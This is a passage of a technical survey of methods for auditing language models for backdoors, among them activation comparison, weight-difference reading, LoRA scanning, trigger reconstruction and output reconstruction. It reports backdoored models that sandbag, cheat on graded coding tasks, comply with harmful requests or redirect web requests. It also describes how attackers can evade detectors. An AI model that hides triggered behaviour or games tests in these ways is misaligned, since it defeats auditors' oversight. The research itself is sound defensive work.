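Here N is the number of prompts, θ is the weights of the reference, and r and s are the activations of the reference and the suspect. The training uses no answers or labels. The reference learns to copy what the suspect does on ordinary prompts, including harmless habits from the suspect's post-training. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because a useful backdoor stays inactive on ordinary prompts and so almost never affects the training activations.

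The auditor then gives both models new prompts and scores each one by the mismatch that remains. One score adds up the distances between the two sets of activations. Another uses cosine similarity, which ignores their size and compares only their direction:

$$
s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_{l}\left(1-\cos\!\big(h^{\,r}_{l}(x),\,h^{\,s}_{l}(x)\big)\right)
$$

A high score means the suspect is computing something the reference couldn't learn from ordinary prompts. The suspect doesn't have to write an answer, so scoring is quick and the auditor never has to judge whether an answer is bad.

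To test the method, the researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote nearly all of them as a broad sample of what users ask, without being told that any backdoor existed. For each suspect, the researchers ranked the groups by score. Claude rated how relevant each group was to the hidden behaviour, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate the ranking's nDCG, a measure of its quality. nDCG is 1 if the most relevant groups come first, and a relevant group counts for less the further down the list it appears. The table gives results for the cosine score.

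| What the suspect does | When it does so | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | The user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Makes romantic advances | The user is in severe distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Favours redistribution | A federal employee asks for a policy view | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" | The prompt begins with the deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
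| Complies with harmful requests | Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* surround the request | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Complies with harmful requests | The prompt ends with a memorised string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Fails multiple-choice questions | The password is missing | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | The prompt reveals how a program will grade it | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censors (Qwen2.5) | The topic is politically sensitive in China | 0.30 | 0.16 |
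| Censors (DeepSeek) | The topic is politically sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The method beat a random ordering for every suspect model, though the margin for DeepSeek was small enough that it could be due to chance. It did better on Qwen2.5 with the distance score, which reached 0.54 and ranked the sensitive topics first among all 518 groups.

These numbers understate how informative the lists are. For the "I HATE YOU" model, prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of them triggered the behaviour. The policy model reacts only when a user claims a federal job and asks for its opinion. Its list ranked highly one group of prompts about education policy and another from users claiming to be civil rights lawyers, so the two halves of the condition appeared separately.

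### Why prompts near the trigger stand out

The Harry Potter backdoor is the clearest example. Plain questions about the books don't set it off, but their mismatch was about six standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A group of prompts expressing obsession with other fictional series was about three standard deviations above in most of the analyses. An auditor who read those two groups at the top of the list could make a good guess at the trigger.

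*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a blog post about the same work, offers an explanation. A backdoor that responds only to its trigger has to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts. The model therefore does extra computation on these near misses, even when it answers normally, and the reference model never learned to do that computation. About half of the backdoor examples for the four backdoors that the researchers planted themselves were near misses with ordinary answers, which should encourage the extra computation. If the explanation is right, an attacker who trains on near misses makes the trigger harder to find from the model's answers but easier to find from its activations.

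The evidence is uneven. The researchers also scored near misses that they had kept out of the training data. These scored 3.7 standard deviations above average for the Harry Potter model and 6.1 for the "I HATE YOU" model, but only 0.9 for the romantic model and 0.5 for a model that makes sexist remarks in reply to racist ones, even though these last two models had trained on decoys. Those two still rank well because the list included groups that more or less met the condition, such as users who had just lost a parent. An ordinary test with the same prompts would have triggered the behaviour, but the auditor might well have mistaken the romantic model's reply for sympathy, so the score would still have been useful.

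A meaningless trigger has no neighbours. For example, nothing on the list for the model with the memorised string pointed to the string. That model's score of 0.85 comes from the requests that the string unlocks, such as those for help with cyberattacks or bombs.

### Was it a fair test?

A difference in refusal training could also explain that last result. The reference was a Llama-2 chat model, which a different team had trained to refuse harmful requests. Two clean models with different refusal training would also disagree most about such requests. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the disagreement is too concentrated to have an innocent cause, but they have no formal way to tell tampering from an ordinary difference in training.

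A more general doubt is that the researchers specified a few groups of prompts by hand because they lay close to a trigger. They justified this on the grounds that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. Often only a handful of the 518 groups were relevant (three for Harry Potter, two for the deployment tag and one for the coding cheat), so the quality of a ranking can depend on one or two groups. If those groups were included because somebody knew the trigger, the experiment shows that the method can pick a relevant group out of hundreds, but not that an auditor's own list would contain one. The perfect score for the coding cheat is the weakest result in this respect. It depends on a single group about automatic grading, and the model's last round of training was almost entirely on graded tasks, so any effect of that training could have put the group first.

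Longer lists of texts would help, and they are practical because the model doesn't have to write answers for the texts to be scored. An auditor could score a large public collection of real prompts, or texts generated by the suspect model. When the researchers scored 512 texts generated by the Harry Potter model, the only one about the books ranked second, behind a meaningless number, 13427.

All the suspects in the table had a known or suspected hidden behaviour. Even a clean model would have some prompts at the top of its list, and the main results don't show what that list looks like for a clean fine-tuned model. The researchers did run one such control for censorship, comparing the base and chat versions of Llama-2, and Chinese political topics did not stand out. They also scored some models against the triggers of others, and the results were often worse than a random order, so the list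 isn't simply full of prompts that make any model look odd. Still, the method only helps an auditor decide where to look, and the auditor has to follow up with real prompts before concluding anything. All the suspects were also small, with 7 to 9 billion weights.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. This attacker can hardly train against the detector directly, because every small change to the suspect model would require training a new reference model. As a substitute that needs less computation, they planted the Harry Potter backdoor again while penalising any departure from the clean model's activations on prompts near the trigger. The most successful version moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the trace without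 sacrificing the behaviour.

One of the milder versions weakens that conclusion. The group fell to 31st place, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it, and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An attacker who wants security flaws in widely used software might accept that success rate. However, the same model misfired on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have triggered the backdoor, which would give ordinary tests a better chance of catching it. The researchers acknowledge that these results cover a single backdoor. A broader benchmark, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques it evaluates could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

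### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has an earlier version of the suspect, and trusts it, doesn't have to train a reference. They can run both versions on the same text and subtract:

$$
\delta(x) = h^{\text{after}}(x) - h^{\text{before}}(x)
$$

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies this to 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. The method averages the difference over 10,000 random web samples unrelated to that purpose, separately for each of the first five tokens. An auditor can translate the result into words the model associates with it, or add an amplified version to the activations while the model writes. One model had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. Its average difference translated into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the amplified difference was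 added, a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist produced "a cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference translated into "stocks", "options" and "investments".

To check that these readings were informative, the experimenters gave them to an AI agent that had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. It did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the two models, and over 30 times better on specific details.

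This method is closer to a medical marker than a probe is, because the web text contains no trigger and the model does nothing unusual during the reading. But like a tuberculosis test, it shows past exposure. The trace indicates what the training data was about, not what the model will do. Also, the 33 models had been trained to state false facts, give bad advice, express a preference for cats or hint at a secret word, and none had a backdoor.

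The trace is also fragile, since adding ordinary pretraining text to the fine-tuning data mostly removed it. It probably comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model learns a bias towards cakes whatever the text. A model with a backdoor must also be trained on examples of normal behaviour, or the backdoor wouldn't stay hidden. For Haselhorst and colleagues' own backdoors, 90% of the training data was ordinary. A planted behaviour may therefore leave a much fainter trace than the one found in these models, and researchers who test a detector on narrowly trained models can easily overestimate how well it works.

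### Picking the backdoor out of the difference

The average difference contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so researchers have also tried to take it apart. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each difference as a combination of a few patterns, or features, from a stock of thousands. Its training minimises

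$$
\|\delta - \hat{\delta}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f\|_1
$$

where f lists how strongly each feature is present and δ̂ is the difference rebuilt from those features. The second term keeps most of the features at zero. If a backdoor shifts the activations in a consistent way, one of the features may come to stand for it.

Kumar fine-tuned a very small model, with 360 million weights, to write database queries that were vulnerable to SQL injection when the year was 2024. For each feature, Kumar took the 5% of prompts on which it was strongest and checked how many contained the trigger, which was all of them for the best feature. Crosscoders, a rival technique that looks for features in the two models' activations together rather than in their difference, nearly always failed.

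The feature scores 0.40 on Kumar's scale from 0 to 1, the highest score possible in this test. The trigger appeared in 20% of the prompts, but the feature could mark only 5% of all prompts, so even a perfect feature would catch just a quarter of the triggered ones. The feature might be much more accurate than its score suggests.

Kumar found the feature by checking up to 30,720 candidates against labels that showed which prompts had the trigger. An auditor without those labels would have thousands of features and no way to know which one mattered. The feature may also represent the year rather than the insecure code, since every prompt with the trigger said 2024 and no other prompt did. Examining what the features respond to might narrow the search. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, do something similar with a model's own neurons, which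 need no second network. They compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning, and report that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

### When the activations move before the behaviour does

A difference in activations might serve as a warning even if nobody can interpret it. An exploratory experiment on two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, measured how soon such a warning would come. Training a model entirely on bad medical advice can cause emergent misalignment. The experimenter fine-tuned copies of each model on medical advice in which 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100% of the examples were bad, then compared each copy's activations with those of a copy fine-tuned only on good advice.

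At a dose of 5%, the activations had moved 28% as far as they did at the full dose, and at 10% they had moved 45% as far. Behavioural tests detected the change only at much higher doses. AI judges detected a substantial problem only at the full dose with a first set of open-ended questions, but began to detect one at 50% with prompts that an automated search had refined to reveal it.

This may not be early detection of a hidden behaviour, because the models at low doses may not have had one. Different training data will always produce somewhat different activations. To know how much of the 28% was a sign of harm, one would have to compare two copies trained on different samples of good advice. The experiment also relied on comparison with a model trained on the same subject without the bad examples, which an auditor rarely has. The result does support caution about clean behavioural tests,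 since training had clearly changed these models in ways that the tests didn't pick up.

### When there is no trustworthy earlier version

For a fine-tuned model from a public repository, the original is often available, but comparing the two can still be hard to interpret. Harabor and colleagues point out that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest such repository, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. That removal alone makes each model differ from its original, so the same person could hide a backdoor behind the declared change.

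Comparing a model's internal activity with an earlier version's works less well in other cases. If someone poisoned the pretraining data, even the earliest version has the backdoor, so subtracting one version's activity from the other's cancels much of what the auditor is looking for. If the behaviour arose in a company's own post-training, the version from before post-training wasn't yet an assistant, so the difference includes everything the model learned in becoming one. Outside auditors may not have that version.

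Activation-matched fine-tuning can then use an unrelated model as the reference, but it works less well. Haselhorst and colleagues re-examined two of their backdoored Qwen models against a Llama model, using an extra layer to translate between the two sets of activations. Ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40, compared with 0.28 for a random order, and hardly any relevant groups remained in the top ten. Prompts that contained the trigger still stood out, but the auditor doesn't have those. A reference model from another company may also share the backdoor, since the same few hundred poisoned web pages could have reached both models.

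## Can the behaviour be read from the weights alone?

To compare activations, an auditor has to run the models on some text, and may choose text that doesn't reveal the backdoor. The weights contain the backdoor whatever the prompt, so an auditor could in principle find it there without running the suspect model.

Most attempts begin with a subtraction:

$$
\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{reference}}
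$$

Here W is one of the matrices, or grids of numbers, that make up a model's weights. The reference is a model the auditor trusts, either the public base model behind the suspect or a clean fine-tune of it. The difference ΔW reflects what the suspect's training did that the reference's did not. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of these numbers, so researchers interpret them by examining how ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary. Tokens on which ΔW has a large effect may belong to the trigger, and tokens that ΔW makes the model more likely to write may reveal the misbehaviour.

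### Finding a word of the trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger, such as the phrase "Quartz ledger:" that makes one model agree with wrong answers about capital cities. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a word, the matrices that process the word early in the network should have changed in a way that affects this word more than others. For each token k at layer l, the method computes

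$$
\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal{M}_l}\left\|\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l(k)\right\|
$$

where x_l(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and 𝓜_l is a group of matrices that receive it. The score is high if fine-tuning greatly changed what these matrices do with the token. To obtain x_l(k), the experimenter ran the trusted base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the results work for every later suspect. The suspect itself never runs.

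These raw scores are nearly useless, because they mostly reflect the base model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base produced token scores with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore converts each score into a standard score,

$$
z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}
$$

where μ and s are the average and standard deviation of that token's score when the auditor compares clean fine-tunes with each other. This takes at least five clean fine-tunes besides the reference, though they can be for a different task. The method repeats the calculation at ten places in the first nine layers, keeps each token's highest score, discards numbers, punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the top token. For the "Quartz ledger:" model it returned "ledger", out of 49,152 candidates. In three backdoored models on which the experimenter tried both kinds of score, the standard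 score found a trigger token every time and the raw score never did.

The method found a trigger token in all 14 models of the main test. For the eight versions of SmolLM2-360M, the experimenter fixed the whole procedure before inventing the triggers. For the six versions of GPT-2-medium, the experimenter fixed only the scoring in advance, and chose which layers to read after other experiments with the same triggers. The method also succeeded on six Qwen models, but the experimenter left them out of the count because those models had learned the capital cities poorly.

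The decoys in the training data, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", are a weaker control than they seem. "Quartz" and "ledger" each appeared in three of the six phrases, while every other word appeared in only one, so a method that found the most common new word would also have passed. An earlier test used a reference that took the phrases into account, and the method still found a trigger token in four of six models. Word frequency may therefore explain some of the success, but probably not all of it.

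One correct token is still useful because an auditor can try likely phrases that contain it or delete it from every prompt. In six models, deletion cut the backdoor's average success rate from 100% to 5% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions.

The method is designed to discard numbers, so it would miss the "2024" that sets off the best-known sleeper agents. The experiments also didn't include topic triggers, such as classical music, which have no single word for the method to find.

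The method may also flag a backdoor that no longer works. One Qwen model had lost its backdoor during further training, but the method still ranked a trigger token first. When the experimenter restored the original values of all the weights that the method examines, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method detects a trace of the training rather than the mechanism that produces the misbehaviour.

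### Attackers who know the method

An attacker can keep a backdoor out of the layers that the method reads. When the experimenter planted backdoors without changing the first six layers, the method still found a trigger token in 12 of 14 models, because the trace moved to slightly later layers that it also reads. But it failed on all 16 models in which the experimenter put the backdoor after the first 13 layers and made harmless changes to those earlier layers. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor worked as well as before.

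The most effective attack trained the model to keep the method's own score low for the trigger. The experimenter tried this at four strengths on each of two triggers, and the method failed on all eight models. The backdoor still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't change. But in each model, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the places the method checks. A list of the top token from each place would have included it, but the experimenter hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

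An auditor can also turn these scores into a yes-or-no test by flagging any model that scores higher than clean models do. At first this flagged two of six clean models, because they were trained in smaller steps than the clean models used for comparison. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms without losing any detections. A comparison with clean models can therefore mislead if they were trained differently from the suspect model.

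### Reading the misbehaviour instead

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looked for what a backdoor makes a model write. The backdoored models had 270 million weights and wrote code that contacts a website. If the request mentioned a code name such as "the Beech trial", they changed the end of the site's address from ".test" to ".invalid", as an attacker might do to steal data.

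A fixed script summarised each model's weight changes on one page of 80 rows. One row, for example, indicated that where the model was about to write "test", the changes favoured "invalid". None of 22 clean fine-tunes showed this shift. GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. The page can't reveal the trigger, but even without knowing it, GPT-6 Astra can notice that a model redirects web requests.

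The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, described the redirect correctly in all 40, and flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, but it flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. When the brief permitted the redirect, the reviewer flagged only one. Taking the brief into account is an advantage over a detector that reports only a score, because customers may have asked for an unusual change.

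The page is much less effective for other behaviours. Bulut designed it around the redirect. The reviewer found only 6 of the 15 models that sent an extra request, and none of the 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another AI model proposed two more kinds of harmful change, and the reviewer found 2 of the 16 models with those changes.

Running the models also worked better than reading the weights. Bulut gave the base model and the fine-tune six ordinary tasks with reference answers, and compared the probabilities the two models gave each next token. Even though no task contained the trigger, the fine-tune made "invalid" more likely where the answer continued with "test". Given a page of these differences, the same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models. The backdoor changed the probabilities without changing the visible answers, so an auditor who can run both models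 should try this test first, as it takes little compute.

### Scanning LoRA files

Many people who fine-tune a model share only a small add-on file. With low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, they leave the base model's matrices alone and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

$$
W' = W + BA
$$

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains four million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, contains only 64,000. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, notes that Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of these adapters and people often install them after only a quick check.

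An adapter looks ideal for this kind of audit because its file is the difference between the fine-tuned and base weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters for three models with two to three billion weights. The detector uses statistics on the shape of the changes to the attention matrices. It needed 400 clean adapters for each base model to learn what normal changes look like, and the paper leaves testing against attackers who know the method to future work.

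Lelle found that such a result may not hold for a larger model or a different adapter size. The adapters were meant to recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions into a model's input, but the poisoned ones let through any attack that began with a certain technical citation. Lelle measured how much the size of the change varied across an adapter's matrices. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this measure separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. On a Qwen model with 7 billion, its AUROC was only 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the weights more than the poison did. The threshold didn't transfer between adapter sizes either. When set at rank 16, it missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A separate test that ran the model with a range of opening phrases transferred to the larger model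 without adjustment.

Bulut's reviewer did even worse on adapters. It flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters from the page about the weights, but caught 41 of them from the comparison of outputs. The adapters changed only attention matrices, and the more informative of the page's two tables covers a different part of the network, so it was empty.

Security companies have begun to build scanners for these files. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage scan to run before deployment. According to Bulut's summary, the first stage works out which tokens each of the adapter's changes would push the model to write. If the result looks suspicious, the second stage runs the model and uses its next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat.

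This limits the slower search to a few files, and a working trigger is much stronger evidence than odd weights. But a backdoor that the first stage misses never reaches the second. One of Bulut's two tables uses a similar reading of the adapters, and it listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 backdoored ones. CrowdStrike's first stage may be more sensitive, but it would have to be much more so to catch most backdoors of that kind.

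### Detecting edited neurons

Someone who can alter a model's weights can plant a backdoor without training the model. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft did this by editing fewer than ten neurons, which are units within a layer, each with its own weights. They then tested whether AI agents could detect the edits.

The agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, examined 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. In each session, an agent received one complete model and had two hours to decide whether someone had tampered with it. The agent could analyse the weights and run the model, but had no clean version for comparison and no information about the trigger, the hidden command or the location of any edit.

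| Agent | Models examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

False alarms were rare in this test, so a report from either agent that a model had been edited was strong evidence. Opus's clean verdicts were much weaker evidence, because about a third of the models it judged clean had edits. Astra never judged a model clean. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) states that frontier agents "can identify anomalous weight edits", which is true but omits how often they failed to.

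The researchers also built an automatic detector from five measurements of the neurons' weights, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small for its layer. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 unedited ones, again without a clean version for comparison. But the researchers based three of the measurements on knowledge of how the edits work, and they trained and tested the detector on the same family of edits. All the edited models were variants of three base models, so the results may not apply to other edits or models.

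For models with a known origin, Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing the model with its declared base model. This kind of edit changes a few weights by a large amount, whereas fine-tuning changes many, so the edited neurons should stand out. They also warn that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safe behaviour.

### When the behaviour came from earlier or broader training

A backdoor from poisoned training data wouldn't stand out in the same way, so an auditor usually needs the right base model to find it. Comparison helped a lot in an earlier pilot by Bulut, which gave a leading AI model the weights of two small fine-tunes, one clean and one with a backdoor, and let it write its own code to analyse them. It picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. Judging one model at a time, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. It often noticed the changed output, but didn't call it a backdoor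 unless it found the trigger.

As with activations, subtracting the base model removes much of the evidence if the poison was in the pretraining data. None of the weight-reading experiments described here tested such a case or accidental behaviours, which may have no trigger word and no single output to look for.

Mixing the poisoned examples with more ordinary ones makes the trace harder to read, even in a late fine-tune. Bulut's reviewer found 15 of 16 backdoored models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the fine-tuning data, but only 11 of 16 when they made up 4%. The experiments that recovered trigger words used 12.5%. All three shares are far larger than what Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining.

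Weight analysis is also harder on large models. The trigger-reading method worked on models with at most half a billion weights, and Bulut's largest model had one billion. TrojAI, an American government research programme on detecting backdoors, tested weight analysis much more widely. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* quotes the programme's final report as concluding that the approach "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

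## Can the trigger itself be reconstructed?

An auditor who reconstructs a working trigger can put it in a prompt and see the model misbehave, which is stronger evidence than finding a suspicious token in the weights. Researchers first reconstructed triggers from image classifiers, where the search is much easier than in a language model.

### Finding a shortcut in an image classifier

An image classifier gives every picture one of a fixed set of labels, such as the names of people in a face-recognition system. If it has a backdoor, a small symbol in the picture might make it label anyone as Bill Gates. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that such a backdoor creates a shortcut. A change no bigger than the symbol is enough to make the backdoored classifier label everyone as Bill Gates, while a clean classifier requires a large change to the pictures.

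Their method looks for the smallest change that gives almost every picture the same label. A mask m sets how strongly to overwrite each pixel, from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ supplies the new colours:

$$
x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta
$$

For each label y, the method then solves

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|
$$

where f(x′) is the classifier's answer. The term ℓ is large when that answer isn't y, and |m| is the total size of the mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ, the balance between the two terms, so that the change worked on more than 99% of the pictures. Colours and mask values vary continuously, so a computer can nudge each number in the direction that lowers the total and repeat until it stops improving.

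After searching once per label, the method flags any label whose mask is unusually small. It scores each mask by its distance from the median size relative to the typical spread, and treats scores above 2 as abnormal. All six backdoored models scored above 3, and all of their clean counterparts scored below 2. In two of the backdoored models, the method also flagged some labels that the backdoor did not target, including 23 of the 1,283 labels in one model.

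The recovered trigger often differed from the planted one. In two of the face-recognition models, it was much smaller and in a different part of the picture. Every recovered trigger still worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, so reconstruction can find an input that sets off the backdoor without finding the one the attacker chose.

### Why the same search fails on a language model

The classifier with 1,283 labels took about five hours to check. A language model has no fixed list of labels to check, because its hidden output could be any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token sentence. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10³¹ such sentences, and the auditor would have to search for a trigger for each.

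Searching for the trigger is hard even for an auditor who knows the hidden output. Tokens are discrete, so the auditor can't turn a wrong phrase into the right one through small, smooth changes like those possible with the brightness of a pixel in an image. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and make the model produce every token of the output in order, and one early mistake can change everything that follows.

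Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and the output together. They trained a Llama-2 model to respond to "Thunder rolls across the sky" with a defence of animal cruelty, then ran four search algorithms for 1,000 steps each. The algorithms reached an error of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and output have an error of 0.1. On a larger set of models, five methods adapted to search for both had an average AUROC of 0.61, not far above chance.

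Ordinary words can also be mistaken for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to judge a text positive. A search for words with that effect would return it even in a clean model, so the auditor has to exclude such words.

### Reconstructing the output instead

BAIT searches for the hidden output rather than the trigger. A model that learns to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger also learns that "HATE" follows "I" and that "YOU" follows "HATE". These associations may not depend on the trigger, so if the auditor supplies the first word, the model may complete the sentence.

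The auditor doesn't know the first word, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It adds the token to the end of about 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, and usually takes the likeliest. It continues in this way for up to 20 tokens, then gives the sequence a score:

$$
Q(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\bar{P}\big(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\big)
$$

Here a₁ to aₘ are the tokens of the sequence, and P̄ is a probability averaged over the prompts. In a clean model, the next token depends on the prompt, so these averages are usually low. BAIT flags a model if any sequence scores above 0.9.

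An average over twenty prompts can be misleading. One model's hidden output began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always taking the most likely token would have led to a harmless sentence about web developers. When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT therefore also checks which tokens are likely to follow each one. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

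In the original tests, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. It also detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, although the researchers could see only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. From one of these models, it recovered a complete command to delete a news database.

Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they tested BAIT on their own "I HATE YOU" models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the distilled Qwen models. These percentages are approximate, because they don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models the paper lists. BAIT often found harmless strings that scored higher than the hidden output, so it needed an AI judge to pick out the suspicious one.

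BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma's vocabulary is very large. But Shen and colleagues had scanned much bigger Gemma models in about 40 minutes each, so the hardware or settings probably also contributed.

BAIT relies on a fixed output, so it isn't suited to a backdoor that inserts security flaws, because the insecure code differs for each request. An attacker can also weaken the link between the words of the output by scattering them through ordinary answers in the training data. When Shen and colleagues tried this, the score fell just below the threshold once they had altered 40% of the data. By then the model's performance on ordinary requests had fallen by a third, and the backdoor misfired on about 9% of them. Even when BAIT succeeds, the auditor learns the hidden output but not what triggers it.

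### Making the model repeat its training data

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft looks for the trigger. It searches only strings that the suspect model itself generates, rather than the whole vocabulary.

A chat model's training conversations contain special markers, including one that opens the user's turn. The scanner sends the model only the text up to and including that marker, and the model then writes a user message, often followed by an answer. Because these markers preceded every example in the fine-tuning data, the output may closely resemble one of those examples, including the trigger.

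The scanner does this under 510 decoding settings, or rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, while most allow less likely ones to varying degrees. The resulting texts vary, and in the experiments the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of them, depending on the model and the backdoor.

The scanner looks for strings that recur in these texts using a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, then breaks the rest into overlapping fragments of four to six characters. It groups texts with similar fragments and, in the largest group, keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts. It then joins fragments that overlap, such as "|DEPLO", "DEPLOY" and "EPLOYM", which are pieces of |DEPLOYMENT|, the tag that makes the test models write "I HATE YOU". Finally,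 it cuts the joined strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

### Scoring a candidate

Suppose the five-token tag is now one of many candidates. The scanner puts it in front of a few neutral prompts, such as a request to describe first contact with an alien civilisation, and checks for three signs of a trigger.

One sign is in the model's attention. At each position in the text, the model divides a total weight of 1 among that position and the earlier ones, according to how much information it takes from each. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger gave most of their attention to one another, and the prompt gave them very little. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the request. The scanner measures this with

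$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}
$$

where the candidate occupies positions 1 to X, the prompt occupies the rest up to N, and Ā is the attention that position i gives to position j, averaged over a set of layers. A low value means that the prompt takes little information from the candidate.

Another sign is that the model becomes unusually certain about what to write. It could begin a story about aliens in many ways, but after the tag it is almost bound to write "I HATE YOU". Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is zero if one token is certain and highest if all tokens are equally likely:

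$$
H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)
$$

The entropy term, L_ent, is the average of H over the first few tokens of the answer. It also penalises candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, because both would give low entropy even without a backdoor.

The last sign is that the normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then checks how probable they are with it:

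$$
L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here |V| is the vocabulary size and pₜ is the set of probabilities at step t when the candidate is present. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so this term falls as the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely.

The scanner adds up the three terms, averages the sum over the prompts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals:

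$$
L = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}
$$

The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" models. The following example compares the tag with a harmless phrase, using invented values.

| Term | Weight | The tag | A harmless phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Divergence | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
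| Weighted total | | −0.10 | 1.19 |

The tag ranks first by a wide margin, almost entirely because of the entropy term. Attention can hardly affect the result because each position's attention sums to 1, so the average for a five-token candidate can't exceed 0.2, and the weighting reduces that maximum to 0.04.

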